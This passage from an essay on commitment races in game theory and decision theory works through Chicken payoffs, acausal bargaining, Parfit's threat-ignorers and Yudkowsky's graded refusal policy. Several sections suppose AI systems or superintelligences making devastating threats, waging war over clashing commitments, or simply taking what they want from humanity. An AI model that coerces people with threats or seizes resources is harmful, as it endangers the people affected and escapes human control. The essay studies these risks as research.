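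If Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi, the agent can't compute the digit during the short first stage. It therefore chooses to pay, and sticks to that choice when it later learns the digit is even. The method also succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor, as long as the predictor can follow the agent's first stage. The agent chooses to take one box, and the predictor foresees this.

How well this works depends on how long the first stage lasts. If it is too short, the agent chooses a policy using beliefs that may be nonsense, and if it is too long, the agent has already learned things it would have done better to ignore. An agent that wants to pay Omega even when the digit is easy to compute has to choose its policy sooner, using worse beliefs. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose f.

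One suggestion in the comments is to add more stages, with each determining how to use the next. This might help in particular cases, but the agent still has to make the first choice with the least knowledge. According to another comment, an agent that chooses too early could give up control to beings it would later stop believing in, like Demski's lizards, while one that chooses too late could miss chances to cooperate with similar agents elsewhere in the universe.

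For a single agent, the compromise looks workable, because experience with similar problems could show roughly how much thought is enough. It's less promising in a conflict. If Ann's first stage is shorter than Ben's, he may be able to work out her policy before he chooses his own. In Chicken, she would benefit from this, so each has a reason to shorten their own first stage. Demski expected the outcome to change a lot when agents use different values of f, but had not worked out how.

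### Updating on computations but not observations

Under another proposal, agents ignore what they observe when choosing a policy but use everything they can compute. Such an agent pays Omega when the coin lands heads. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent pays only if it hasn't computed the digit. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it has no reason to rush into a policy before it understands the game. It loses money when Omega uses digits that it can compute, but the loss may be small if such cases are rare.

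Soto doubts there is a sharp line between computing something and observing it. Ann might work out a digit of pi in her head, use a calculator or look it up in a table. A defender of the proposal replied that the line is clear enough in practice, since we can distinguish an agent's internal calculations from what reaches it through its senses. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski still favours being updateless about observations and doubts that being updateless about logic makes sense, but is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

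A bigger problem is that other agents might not follow the same rule. Suppose Ann updates on her computations, while Ben commits to Daring before he has thought about her. She works out that he will Dare, treats this as settled, and Swerves. In acausal bargaining, she learns nearly everything about his choice from this kind of reasoning. Being updateless about observations therefore protects her very little, and Ben can treat her as a responsive agent.

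Ann could make up for this by committing another way, such as building a second agent to act for her. But she would have to do it before working out what Ben will do, when she still knows little about which commitments are safe.

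## The argument that being modelled creates pressure to commit early

An agent that commits before it understands the other side can easily commit to the wrong thing. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that agents have strong reasons to take this risk, because an agent that waits may end up adapting to another agent's commitments. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing disaster, though he does not think disaster is the most likely result.

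His argument has four premises:

1. Some agents are responsive.
2. Agents can make commitments that bind, and others can find out about them.
3. An agent that commits before a responsive agent does can therefore largely control what the responsive agent does.
4. The longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is to discover what others have committed to. If it is responsive, it will then adapt to them.

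Each agent therefore has a reason to commit sooner than would be best for all of them together. Agents that commit without knowing about each other's commitments may also discover too late that those commitments conflict.

This can happen even when the agents aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies, but use different bargaining solutions to decide what counts as bullying. They meet many years later and end up at war.

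### When committing pays

Suppose Ann can either commit to Daring or stay responsive. She thinks there is a probability r that Ben is responsive, and that otherwise he has already committed to Dare. If she commits, she gets 5 when he yields and −9 when he doesn't, so she can expect

5r − 9(1 − r) = 14r − 9.

If she stays responsive, she Swerves and gets 1 when Ben has committed. When he hasn't, suppose they both Swerve and get 3 each. She can then expect

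3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r.

Committing is better when r is above 5/6. If r is 0.9, for example, Ann expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from staying responsive. But if Ben has the same beliefs about her, he also commits, and both get −9.

The choice between committing and staying responsive is itself a game of Chicken with the same payoffs as the original, so the argument doesn't show that agents should always race to commit. Once more than one agent in six has committed to Dare, an agent that knows this does better by staying responsive. A race also tends to reduce the number of responsive agents left to exploit, since those who understand what is happening have a reason to stop being responsive.

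But Ann has to estimate r before she has learned much about Ben, and she may not discover that her estimate is wrong until they crash. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), agents make commitments at different times while uncertain about each other's commitments. The model doesn't assume that their beliefs are accurate or that they reach an equilibrium. If agents can be badly wrong about r, we can't infer much about how often they will crash from an equilibrium in which only one in six commits.

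### One more step of thought

Ann also has to decide when to commit. Suppose she is about to commit to Daring but could think for one more step first, which would improve her decision by an amount worth g to her. While she thinks, however, she may discover, with probability h, that Ben has made a commitment he would not have made if she had committed first. She would then get 1 instead of 5. The delay therefore lowers her expected payoff by 4h, and she should stop thinking if g is less than 4h. If h is 10%, she should stop unless the extra step is worth at least 0.4.

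When Ann loses 4 in this way, Ben gains 4, because he gets 5 instead of 1. The extra step therefore makes them better off in total whenever g is positive. But Ann counts the 4 that goes to Ben as a loss, so she stops too early, and Ben has the same reason to stop too early.

Ann's thinking may also benefit Ben. Suppose the step gives her a 2% chance of discovering that he committed long ago, so that they would crash if she committed blindly. Swerving instead raises her payoff from −9 to 1 and his from −9 to 5. The 2% chance of this discovery therefore adds 0.2 to her expected payoff and 0.28 to his. With h still at 10%, the step also lowers her expected payoff by 0.4, so she commits without taking it, although it would have made them 0.48 better off in total.

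Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking most of the pot, which ends the game. Both would gain if they kept passing for a while, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. If they reason backwards from the last turn, the first player takes the money immediately. A commitment race can end worse, because both sides can commit at once, whereas players in the centipede game can't both take the pot.

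More thought isn't always better for everyone, though. The research organisation Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. Two farmers can agree to insure each other against a bad harvest, but once they know whose crops have failed, the farmer with the good harvest has no reason to sign. Waiting would then make g negative for the pair. This supports reaching agreements early, but it doesn't support blind commitments, which involve no agreement between the agents.

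### What acausal bargaining adds

In an ordinary game of Chicken, Ann can think about strategy for as long as she likes without learning whether Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, because she learns that by looking. In acausal bargaining, she learns about his commitments by thinking, so the reasoning that would improve her own commitment may also reveal his.

Committing may also take less effort, because an agent that others can model can commit just by having a policy it will really keep. Kokotajlo describes many observers watching an agent's thoughts and basing their own decisions on them, which he thinks puts the agent under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer.

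Clashes also become harder to avoid. If Ann's steering wheel lands on the road in front of Ben while he still has his own, he can Swerve. They crash only if they throw out their wheels at nearly the same time. In acausal bargaining, her commitment affects him only if he thinks far enough to discover it. If he protects himself by stopping before then, he also misses the warning that would have prevented a crash.

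*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that there is no real hurry because an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the others, and before its own thinking has used so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. Until then, it can think carefully about what to commit to.

This seems right if an agent can keep its thoughts about strategy separate from its thoughts about particular opponents. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can do something similar by closing the channels through which it would learn about others' commitments. Suppose Ann wants to adopt a sophisticated policy but can't yet make it credible. If she shows Ben that she won't find out what he demands in the meantime, he has less to gain from demanding a lot. But DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because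 Ben might close his channels too.

The 2025 post now has two notes that weaken its conclusion. According to the first, agents might imagine each other accurately by accident while deciding what to commit to. The second, added three days later, describes a "potentially fatal flaw". A careful agent may meet one that committed to an extreme demand without considering whether anyone would yield. A policy of resisting couldn't have deterred that agent, so the careful agent does better to make an exception and yield. Agents that commit thoughtlessly then win, much like the accidental cardboard in the 2009 discussion, and the race to commit early may return.

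### Commitments that might fail

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make binding commitments more easily than people, because they could alter their own code. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that if AI systems can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments might become more credible and therefore more attractive. Neither ability is guaranteed. If Ann binds herself but Ben doesn't believe it, she risks a crash without gaining any influence over him.

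Economists have studied a different kind of doubt, about whether a bargainer who tries to commit will later be able to back down. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first formal model of Schelling's ideas. Two players announce demands. If these add up to more than there is to share, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Each may demand a lot in the hope that its own loss would be large and the other's small. Crawford showed that this can lead to disagreement, and that when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement.

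Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached an even bleaker result in 2008. In their model, attempting to commit slightly reduces a player's payoff and succeeds with a fixed probability q. If the attempt fails, the player can still give way.

To see why this leads to conflict, suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a prize worth 1, which they would split equally if neither were committed. Ben tries to commit to taking all of it. If he succeeds, Ann gets nothing whether or not she has committed. If he fails, she gets everything if she has committed and half if she hasn't. Apart from the small cost, trying can't hurt her. The same is true for Ben, so both try, and with probability q² both succeed and lose the whole prize. If q is 1/2, each can expect 3/8 minus the cost of trying, compared with 1/2 if neither had tried.

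This argument depends on giving way being just as bad as a clash. In Chicken, giving way is worth 10 more. If Ben tries to commit to Daring, Ann's expected gain from trying as well is

q(2 − 12q),

assuming that both drivers learn which attempts have succeeded before they choose. She should therefore try regardless of what Ben does only if q is below 1/6. At 10%, both try, they crash once in a hundred games, and each averages 2.88 instead of 3. So when commitments are unreliable, agents may attempt them more freely, but fewer of the attempts end in a crash. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, finds that as both players' power to commit shrinks to zero, outcomes approach a version of the Nash bargaining solution.

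Clashes may also disappear if the chance that a commitment succeeds depends on how much a player demands. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to stick to their demands. Suppose Ann demands 90% and will not move. Ben can get 10% by giving way, so he holds out if backing down would cost him more than 10%. Ann's large demand strengthens Ben's commitment, because if she had demanded 60%, he would hold out only if backing down cost him more than 40%.

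Dutta finds that players who face the same uncertain cost always reach agreement. If their costs are independent, disagreement also disappears when high costs are common enough. This contrasts with the 2008 model, in which the chance that a commitment succeeds doesn't depend on the demand.

Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When they announced their incompatible demands, neither knew how the public would react. Hazare then attracted enormous support, which he would have lost by backing down. Both sides could see this before either had to concede, and the government gave way. Agents who never communicate have no such chance to learn more and then concede unless they build one into their policies. Chicken also has no moderate version of Dare, though many real conflicts allow smaller demands.

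*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) finds that when commitments wear off with time, bargainers start with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual deal. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, wasteful equilibria always exist when a deal needs everyone's consent, but never when a majority is enough. Presumably this is because a majority can leave out anyone who asks for too much, which two agents in conflict cannot do.

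### Reputation and precedent

Kokotajlo accepts that concern for their reputation usually protects responsive agents, but this depends on the stakes. Suppose that if Ann yields to Ben, every later opponent will Dare against her, and she will get 1 in each game instead of 3. If she stands firm against a committed Ben, they crash and she gets −9 instead of 1. She loses 10 now and gains 2 in each later game, so standing firm is worthwhile if she expects more than five later games. If a crash gave her −99, she would need to expect more than 50.

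This is one reason Kokotajlo isn't reassured by how rarely people make serious threats today. He thinks AI systems could make more devastating threats, and might not believe that other powerful agents exist who would exploit weakness. People are also bad at binding themselves to commitments. When a friend of his was a toddler, she would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked.

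Still, when past deals affect later ones, commitments can support fair outcomes. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new prize in every round. Each player either stays flexible or gives up a small amount of payoff to commit to a demand of at least half. If the demands are incompatible, nobody gets that round's prize. If only one player commits, the other gets the rest. If both stay flexible, they divide the prize according to a status quo.

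Suppose first that the status quo doesn't depend on what the players do. Then no player ever commits to less than the whole prize. Commitment takes resources, so players consider only demands above the status quo shares they would get anyway. Any two such demands clash, so a smaller demand doesn't avoid conflict with a committed opponent, and it gets less from a flexible one.

This is wasteful even when there is no clash, because Pei assumes that each additional bit of the prize is worth less to a player than the last. For example, if a player's payoff is the square root of their share, an equal split gives the two players a total payoff of 1.41, but in equilibrium their average total is never more than 1.

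Now suppose that each division becomes the status quo for the next round. A player who gives way once may then get a smaller share for many rounds. Pei proves that when players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding exactly half in almost every round. When they start from an equal split, a player whose share ever rises above half goes on to get nearly everything, so neither can risk being flexible for long. A player who demands the whole prize succeeds only if the other is flexible in that round, which is rare.

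These equilibria don't depend on the players destroying value to punish each other. But Pei shows only that they exist, not that the players will find them. The players must also meet repeatedly and observe the current status quo, so the model is a poor description of agents who bargain once and never meet.

Agents who are widely modelled may nevertheless have something like a precedent to protect. If Ann would yield to Ben, she would presumably yield to anyone in his position, and everyone who models her can tell. This gives her a stronger reason to stand firm. Unfortunately, being widely modelled also makes an aggressive commitment more valuable, since a single policy of Daring can influence every responsive agent who models her.

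### Unequal power

A sufficiently powerful agent doesn't need to race to commit first. If Ann's car were so heavy that a crash gave her 2 instead of −9, she would do better by Daring whatever Ben did, and he would have to Swerve. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* says that a superintelligence facing humanity could likewise take what it wanted. Its example of a commitment race instead involves two superintelligences on opposite sides of the universe, neither of which can overpower the other.

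A smaller advantage has mixed effects. If a crash gave Ann −1 and Ben −9, she would commit whenever she thought he was more than 50% likely to yield, while he would still need to be more than 83% sure that she would yield. This makes it easier for both to see who should give way, but also gives Ann a stronger reason to commit early. Kokotajlo worries about cases like this, because an AI system that others can't easily retaliate against has less to lose by making threats.

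### Agents too sensible to race

Capable AI systems might see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that this depends on how wise a system is when it commits, and the race pushes it to commit while it is still learning. The system will weigh this pressure against its reasons to wait, but it will still commit sooner than it otherwise would. Even a system wiser than we are could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

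A related objection is that an AI system which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments for acting immediately, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to count on it. The calculation above also seems to count against the objection, because committing is reasonable for an agent that thinks r is 0.9, and that belief could be mistaken without being silly.

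Greater ability might not correct such mistakes, since even very capable agents can start from different beliefs. The 2025 post is more hopeful, forecasting that superintelligences will predict each other's biases well enough for their demands to nearly match, at least when they are dividing something like a pie and can each ask for about half.

People who can commit first don't seem to demand as much as they could. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which a proposer and a responder divided €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer no worse off than without a deal. Instead, responders asked for about half, or slightly more.

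In another version, both players could commit at the same time. The theory predicted that proposers would not commit, since they could do at least as well by waiting to see what the responder demanded. They committed anyway, and both sides asked for about half. In the later rounds of both versions, players wasted almost none of the money, while refusals continued to waste a significant amount in the ordinary ultimatum game, where nobody could commit in advance.

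Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. The experiment shows that the ability to commit doesn't by itself make people greedy. But an equal split of €12 is a very obvious focal point, and the players shared norms that made it attractive. Agents with different goals, bargaining over things they value differently, may not have a division that both recognise as equal.

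### Agents who reason alike

The case for committing also looks weaker if Ben reasons as Ann does, because an argument that convinces her will probably convince him too. Suppose that if she commits, he also commits with probability b and otherwise yields, and that if she doesn't commit, they both Swerve. Committing is then worth 5 − 14b to her and Swerving is worth 3, so committing is better only if b is below 1/7.

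We can combine this with the earlier calculation. Let s be the probability that Ben will make the same choice as Ann, and u the probability that he has committed to Dare whatever she does. Otherwise, he is responsive. Committing is better for her only if

7s + 6u < 1.

Even if nobody has committed yet, a 15% chance that Ben's choice will match hers is enough to make committing a mistake. If there is also a 5% chance that he has already committed, a 10% chance of a match is enough to remove any advantage from committing.

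Similarity also weakens the pressure to stop thinking. Ann wanted to stop early because Ben might commit while she was still thinking. If he is certain to think for exactly as long as she does, she can't get ahead of him by stopping sooner. The drawback of 4h disappears, leaving only the benefit of thinking further.

This reasoning is most convincing for two copies of the same AI system that have the same information and face mirror-image choices, and less convincing when their positions differ. If Ann would lose much less than Ben in a crash, Ben could follow the same reasoning and conclude that he should yield.

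It also doesn't work for a causal decision theorist. If she expects Ben to hold back, she will think she can gain 2 by committing, however alike they are.

A more basic limitation is that both agents have to think long enough to consider their similarity. Suppose Ben commits after a few steps of reasoning, before it occurs to him that Ann might be doing the same. When Ann considers their similarity and decides to hold back, her decision is evidence about what Ben would have done with more thought, but he has already committed.

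## Policies that give no reward for committing first

Ben gains by committing early only if Ann gives way when she finds out. If he can tell that she wouldn't, he has no reason to hurry. So an agent might avoid the race by adopting a policy under which other agents gain nothing by committing early.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined an early version of this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a world where nobody can deceive anyone else and nobody does what they believe will be worse for themselves. These people are much like responsive agents whom everyone can model.

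Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose you say you will do something unless I do as you ask. This is a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for me. "Swerve or I'll crash into you" is a threat. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, because it would rather have the house than nothing.

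In this world, a person can gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out threats. Everyone would believe his threats and give in, because refusing would be worse for them. He could get the largest share of any joint project by threatening to pull out, or even enslave the others. The others can defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who ignore threats even when giving in would be better for them. A threat-fulfiller won't knowingly threaten a threat-ignorer, since he would then have to carry out the threat and suffer for it.

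Parfit then describes how this defence can end in disaster. Two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that could destroy it. He makes the other his slave by threatening to set it off. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. So the slave turns himself into a threat-ignorer, in a way his master can see, and this frees him. But one day the master forgets about the change. He wants a coconut the other man has just picked, and repeats his usual threat. The former slave refuses, knowing what will follow, and the master blows them both up.

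Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, since this almost certainly meant freedom and the risk was small. But he thinks refusing the coconut was irrational, since it was disastrous for the former slave and better for no one. Defenders of updatelessness would presumably call the refusal rational too, because it follows from the policy that looked best beforehand.

In an appendix, Parfit points out that a threat-ignorer can be a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore everybody else's threats. Ignoring threats only prevents losses, but making them can leave a person better off than before, at someone else's expense. He argues that each person would probably do better to become both a threat-ignorer and a threat-fulfiller, provided this didn't cause everyone else to do the same. If everyone did, they might all be worse off, because nobody would gain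 from threats any longer and somebody might still make one by mistake.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky has proposed a milder policy than ignoring every threat. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, and Ben thinks that $5 each is fair. If Ann demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. She can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so she would have done better to propose an equal split. In general, if she demands D dollars, where D is more than 5, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/D.

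| Ann's demand | Ben accepts just under | Ben's average payoff | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% of the time | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Ben could also deter Ann by refusing every offer below $5. But if she made such an offer anyway, he would get nothing, whereas under Yudkowsky's policy he accepts even a $1 offer more than half the time.

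In one of Yudkowsky's works of fiction, children learn this policy by dividing twelve sweets. If another child demands seven, they accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. If the demand is eight, the probability is below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin, so that larger demands earn less on average. Their teachers stress that the children refuse only to make an unfair offer unprofitable, rather than to retaliate, because the offer may be an honest mistake.

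Ann can't get around this policy by committing earlier, because Ben's response doesn't depend on when she made her demand. Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races happen only between agents who in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed.

### What it costs to resist in Chicken

In Chicken, the fair outcome is presumably for both drivers to Swerve and get 3 each. Suppose Ann Swerves if Ben does, but if he has committed to Dare, she Swerves only with probability s. By committing, he can then expect

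5s − 9(1 − s) = 14s − 9,

which is below 3 if s is below 6/7. So Ann gives way just under six times in seven, and Ben does better by Swerving.

If Ben commits anyway, they crash about one time in seven, and Ann's average payoff is about −0.43. She would get 1 by always yielding and −9 by never yielding.

Resisting is worthwhile for Ann if enough opponents take her policy into account. Suppose that with probability k, Ben has already committed and can't respond to her policy. Otherwise, he predicts it and does what is best for himself. If she always yields, he Dares whether or not he has committed, and she gets 1. If she resists one time in seven, her expected payoff is 3(1 − k) − 0.43k, which is more than 1 if k is below 7/12, or about 58%. Never yielding to a committed opponent beats always yielding only if k is below 1/6. Ann can therefore benefit from resisting occasionally even if she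 can't deter many of her opponents.

A worse crash doesn't lower Ann's average payoff under this policy much, as long as the crash is equally bad for both drivers. If a crash gave each driver −99, Ann would need to crash only about once in 52 games to keep Ben's average payoff below 3, and she would average −0.92 against a committed opponent. However bad the crash, her average payoff is at most about 2 lower than if she always yielded.

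The policy leaves its user worse off against an opponent with less to lose. If a crash gave Ben −1 and Ann −9, she would have to crash a third of the time to deter him, and would average −2.33 if he committed anyway. She also needs to know his payoffs. If she overestimates how much a crash would hurt him, she yields too often, and he gains by committing. One defender of the policy recommends never giving in to a threat from someone whose payoffs are completely unknown, but this brings back the danger of Parfit's island.

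Ann must also go through with the crash when the random draw calls for it. Swerving would then give her 1 instead of −9, so she is in much the same position as the man with the coconut. If Ben expects her to back out, the policy doesn't deter him.

### When standards of fairness differ

Ann may demand $6 because she thinks it is fair, perhaps because she did more of the work. If Ben thinks $5 is fair, he accepts five times in six, and on average they lose one sixth of the $10. If he refused every offer below $5, they would lose all $10.

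Almost all of this loss falls on Ben. Ann averages just under $5, about what she would have got from an equal split, while he averages $3.33 instead of $5. She therefore has little reason to reconsider her standard. The loss grows if Ben's standard favours him. If he thinks Ann deserves only $4, he accepts her demand for $6 two times in three, and they lose a third of the money on average.

Graded refusal would also help with the earlier clash between two bargaining solutions, in which Ann demanded 100 and Ben thought she should get 77. If Ann proposes 100 for herself and 70 for Ben, he can accept just under 77% of the time. She then averages almost 77 and he averages about 54, whereas both would get nothing if neither gave way. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which went to war over the same difference, would fight only about 23% of the time under this policy.

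The children in Yudkowsky's story play repeatedly and gradually converge on a shared idea of what is fair. It's less clear that strangers should adjust their standards like this. If Ben becomes more generous whenever Ann rejects his offers, she can gain by rejecting offers she would otherwise accept. If neither ever adjusts, they keep losing money, and in complicated negotiations the losses could approach those from never giving in. Agents who bargain once and never communicate can't converge gradually as the children do.

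Yudkowsky proposed an earlier scheme in 2013 that doesn't rely on chance. Each side prepares a list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair, say 100 for each. In the next outcome, it gets 98 and the other side gets 99, then 96 and 98, and so on. The two sides work down their lists until they find an outcome that both can accept. Neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, because each step leaves the other side with less. If their standards aren't too far apart, they settle on an outcome between the two and waste only a little.

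*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives an example in which one side refuses to take part. Friendly is an AI system with human values, and Clippy is one without them. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the scheme, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. It also reasons that if they do use the scheme, Friendly will have less to fear from a clash and will demand more. So Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the scheme, which is hard. (DiGiovanni has since worked on this problem as part of research on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how a game is played that leave no player worse off.)

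### Why the other side might not adapt

Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent demands a fair share and rejects other demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that the policy prevents conflict only if almost every capable agent adopts it, or if those who don't will adapt to those who do.

Even if all sufficiently capable agents would reason their way to the same policy, agents may have to make important bargaining decisions before they are that capable, especially in a race. Two agents with the same decision theory might also model a situation differently, or notice different evidence about each other.

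Agents may also learn different lessons from experience, because how well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give way may learn to demand a lot, while one that has mostly met stubborn opponents may learn to be careful.

Alternatively, Ben might adopt the Fair Policy and Ann might adapt to it. But she may have made her demand unconditional to avoid exploitation, as he did.

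Ann could turn the method against him. Soto imagines a player who checks which standard of fairness the other side uses and punishes anyone whose standard differs from their own. Suppose Ann thinks she deserves $6. She demands $6 if Ben would be certain to accept it, but $9 if he insists on equal shares. In the second case, Ben accepts $1 just under five times in nine, so he averages about 56 cents, when he could have had $4 by adopting her standard.

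This punishment costs Ann little. Under Ben's policy she averages just under $5 however much she demands, so she gets almost as much by demanding $9 as by offering an equal split. Ben could make the punishment cost her more by refusing large demands more often. If he accepted $1 only half the time, she would average $4.50, but his own average would fall to 50 cents.

Yudkowsky replied that superintelligent agents wouldn't compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He expects them to play in a way that gives an opponent no reason to try. If an opponent were foolish enough to try anyway, he would refuse every offer below $9, so the opponent would gain nothing from the extra sophistication.

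Soto accepts that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but asks why most of them would. The idea that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, and agents with different starting beliefs may not share it. A young superintelligence that thinks most others are modelling it and adapting to it has a reason to be stubborn. When Yudkowsky's agent turns down $1, it loses money too. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) writes that he has found no convincing argument that most superintelligences will converge on compatible notions of fairness.

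The objection seems right that nothing in the logic of commitment favours fair demands over unfair ones, but there are other reasons to expect fair demands to do better. DiGiovanni notes that a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, which makes it less risky, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical divisions. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he does not think this is certain, because some may have unusual values or beliefs that make risking conflict look worthwhile.

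### From a rule for one game to a decision theory

Yudkowsky's rule covers how Ben should respond once he has decided that $5 is fair, but not how he should reach that figure or what he should do in a game with many players and no obvious equal split. Wei Dai wrote that he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009, and that he and others had got stuck at about the same place. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally.

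Dai was also less sure that a good solution exists. He thought the best anyone can do might be to try to win the race by making good commitments quickly while limiting the damage if they clash, or to mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, and had no way to derive one from first principles.

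Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he worries that people may build AI systems that don't. He says that experts asked to explain rationality today will offer causal or evidential decision theory, or the rule of responding optimally to whatever an opponent does. An AI system might also learn to be responsive because this works well when no other agents are around, and then discover commitment races before it has learned anything better.

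He therefore suggests looking beyond simple decision theories. A wise person with good tools might handle commitment races better than any of them, and cultures in which people swore binding oaths may have useful lessons about fairness. One of his more specific proposals is an agent that maximises its expected payoff subject to a constraint against being exploited. The agent checks each action it considers and rejects any that would clearly amount to being exploited.

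This depends on how well the agent recognises exploitation. An opponent that can simulate the agent in detail might search for a deal that takes most of what the agent has without triggering the constraint. Kokotajlo suggests that the agent could count any deal found by such a search as exploitation, though this works only if the agent suspects a search. He would also let the agent revise its idea of exploitation through moral reasoning, as long as it applies the constraint to that reasoning too. Otherwise an opponent might persuade it to drop its defences. A constraint that is too broad would also rule out good deals.

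A critic replied that the constraint works only against opponents who adapt. Some opponents may have adopted the opposite constraint, refusing to settle for a fair share, because they too feared losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. By that definition, nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, though others can still hurt it. In Chicken, for example, an agent that never yields to a committed driver isn't exploited, but it crashes and receives a payoff of −9.

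He accepts that the constraint may not be worthwhile if enough opponents are like this, but he thinks it also makes such opponents less common. When many agents have defences against exploitation, an aggressive one wastes resources on fights, and the others may join forces against it.

Another objection is that AI systems may learn how to respond to threats from people, who often respond badly. Governments negotiate with terrorists, for example, and many people give in to empty threats. Kokotajlo replies that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. This is less reassuring for agents with no government above them. Human exploiters also have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI system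 to replace them.

### Limiting the damage when demands overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a rule for two superintelligences that each commit to a share of a pie before learning the other's demand. If the demands total more than the whole pie, each destroys any part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand left over. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every percentage point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

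Say both demand 51%. They start with 50% each, and each destroys one point of the other's share because the other's demand left it only 49%. Both are now two points short of their demands, so each destroys another point. At 48%, they are three points short, and each destroys another half point. The process ends with 47% each.

Under this rule, two equal demands that overlap destroy three times the overlap. If both sides demand 55% of the pie, each keeps 35%. If both demand 60%, each keeps 20%, and if both demand two thirds, nothing is left.

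The extra punishment discourages greedy guesses. Suppose Ann demands 51% and Ben demands 70%, hoping that she will turn out to want only 30%. If she only cut him back to 49%, he would lose nothing by trying, since that was the most he could have got from her anyway. When both apply the full rule, Ben gets 28% and Ann gets 9%. Ben would have done better to demand 49%, and his mistake also greatly reduces Ann's share.

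The post originally presented the rule as part of a solution to commitment races. On 13 April 2025, its author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The "potentially fatal flaw" that followed three days later is that a careful agent does better by making an exception to the rule and yielding to opponents it couldn't have deterred. In Chicken, Ann gets 1 by yielding to such a driver and about −0.43 by resisting one time in seven.

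The exception is hard to apply because, as with the cardboard marked "Dare", Ann has to know why her opponent is stubborn. If she yields to anyone who seems as mindless as a boulder in the road, opponents have a reason to seem mindless, or to send someone who can't negotiate. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to offer a refund.

If unfair bargainers often disguise themselves as boulders, one answer is for Ann to become suspicious of boulders in general and resist them more often. The disguise then stops working, but she will sometimes crash into real boulders, which gains her nothing.

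The post's author came to think this answer might be right. For it to work, Ann's policy has to influence agents too simple to model her in detail. This may be possible because her decisions may be built from simpler pieces of reasoning that such agents can imagine and respond to. If so, her resistance could still deter them. The author is no longer confident that commitment races end fairly, and now defends the rule only as a way to stop a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster.

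## Commitments that leave room for later agreement

An agent that wants to commit early could fix part of its policy now and decide the rest once it knows more, but a rival may find a way to exploit whatever the agent leaves open.

### Fixing the rule but not the demand

Ann could commit now to a procedure for reaching deals later. When she meets another bargainer, they would use a set method to agree on a model of the world, then apply a bargaining solution, such as Nash's, to that model. Her demand would then depend on what they both know when they meet.

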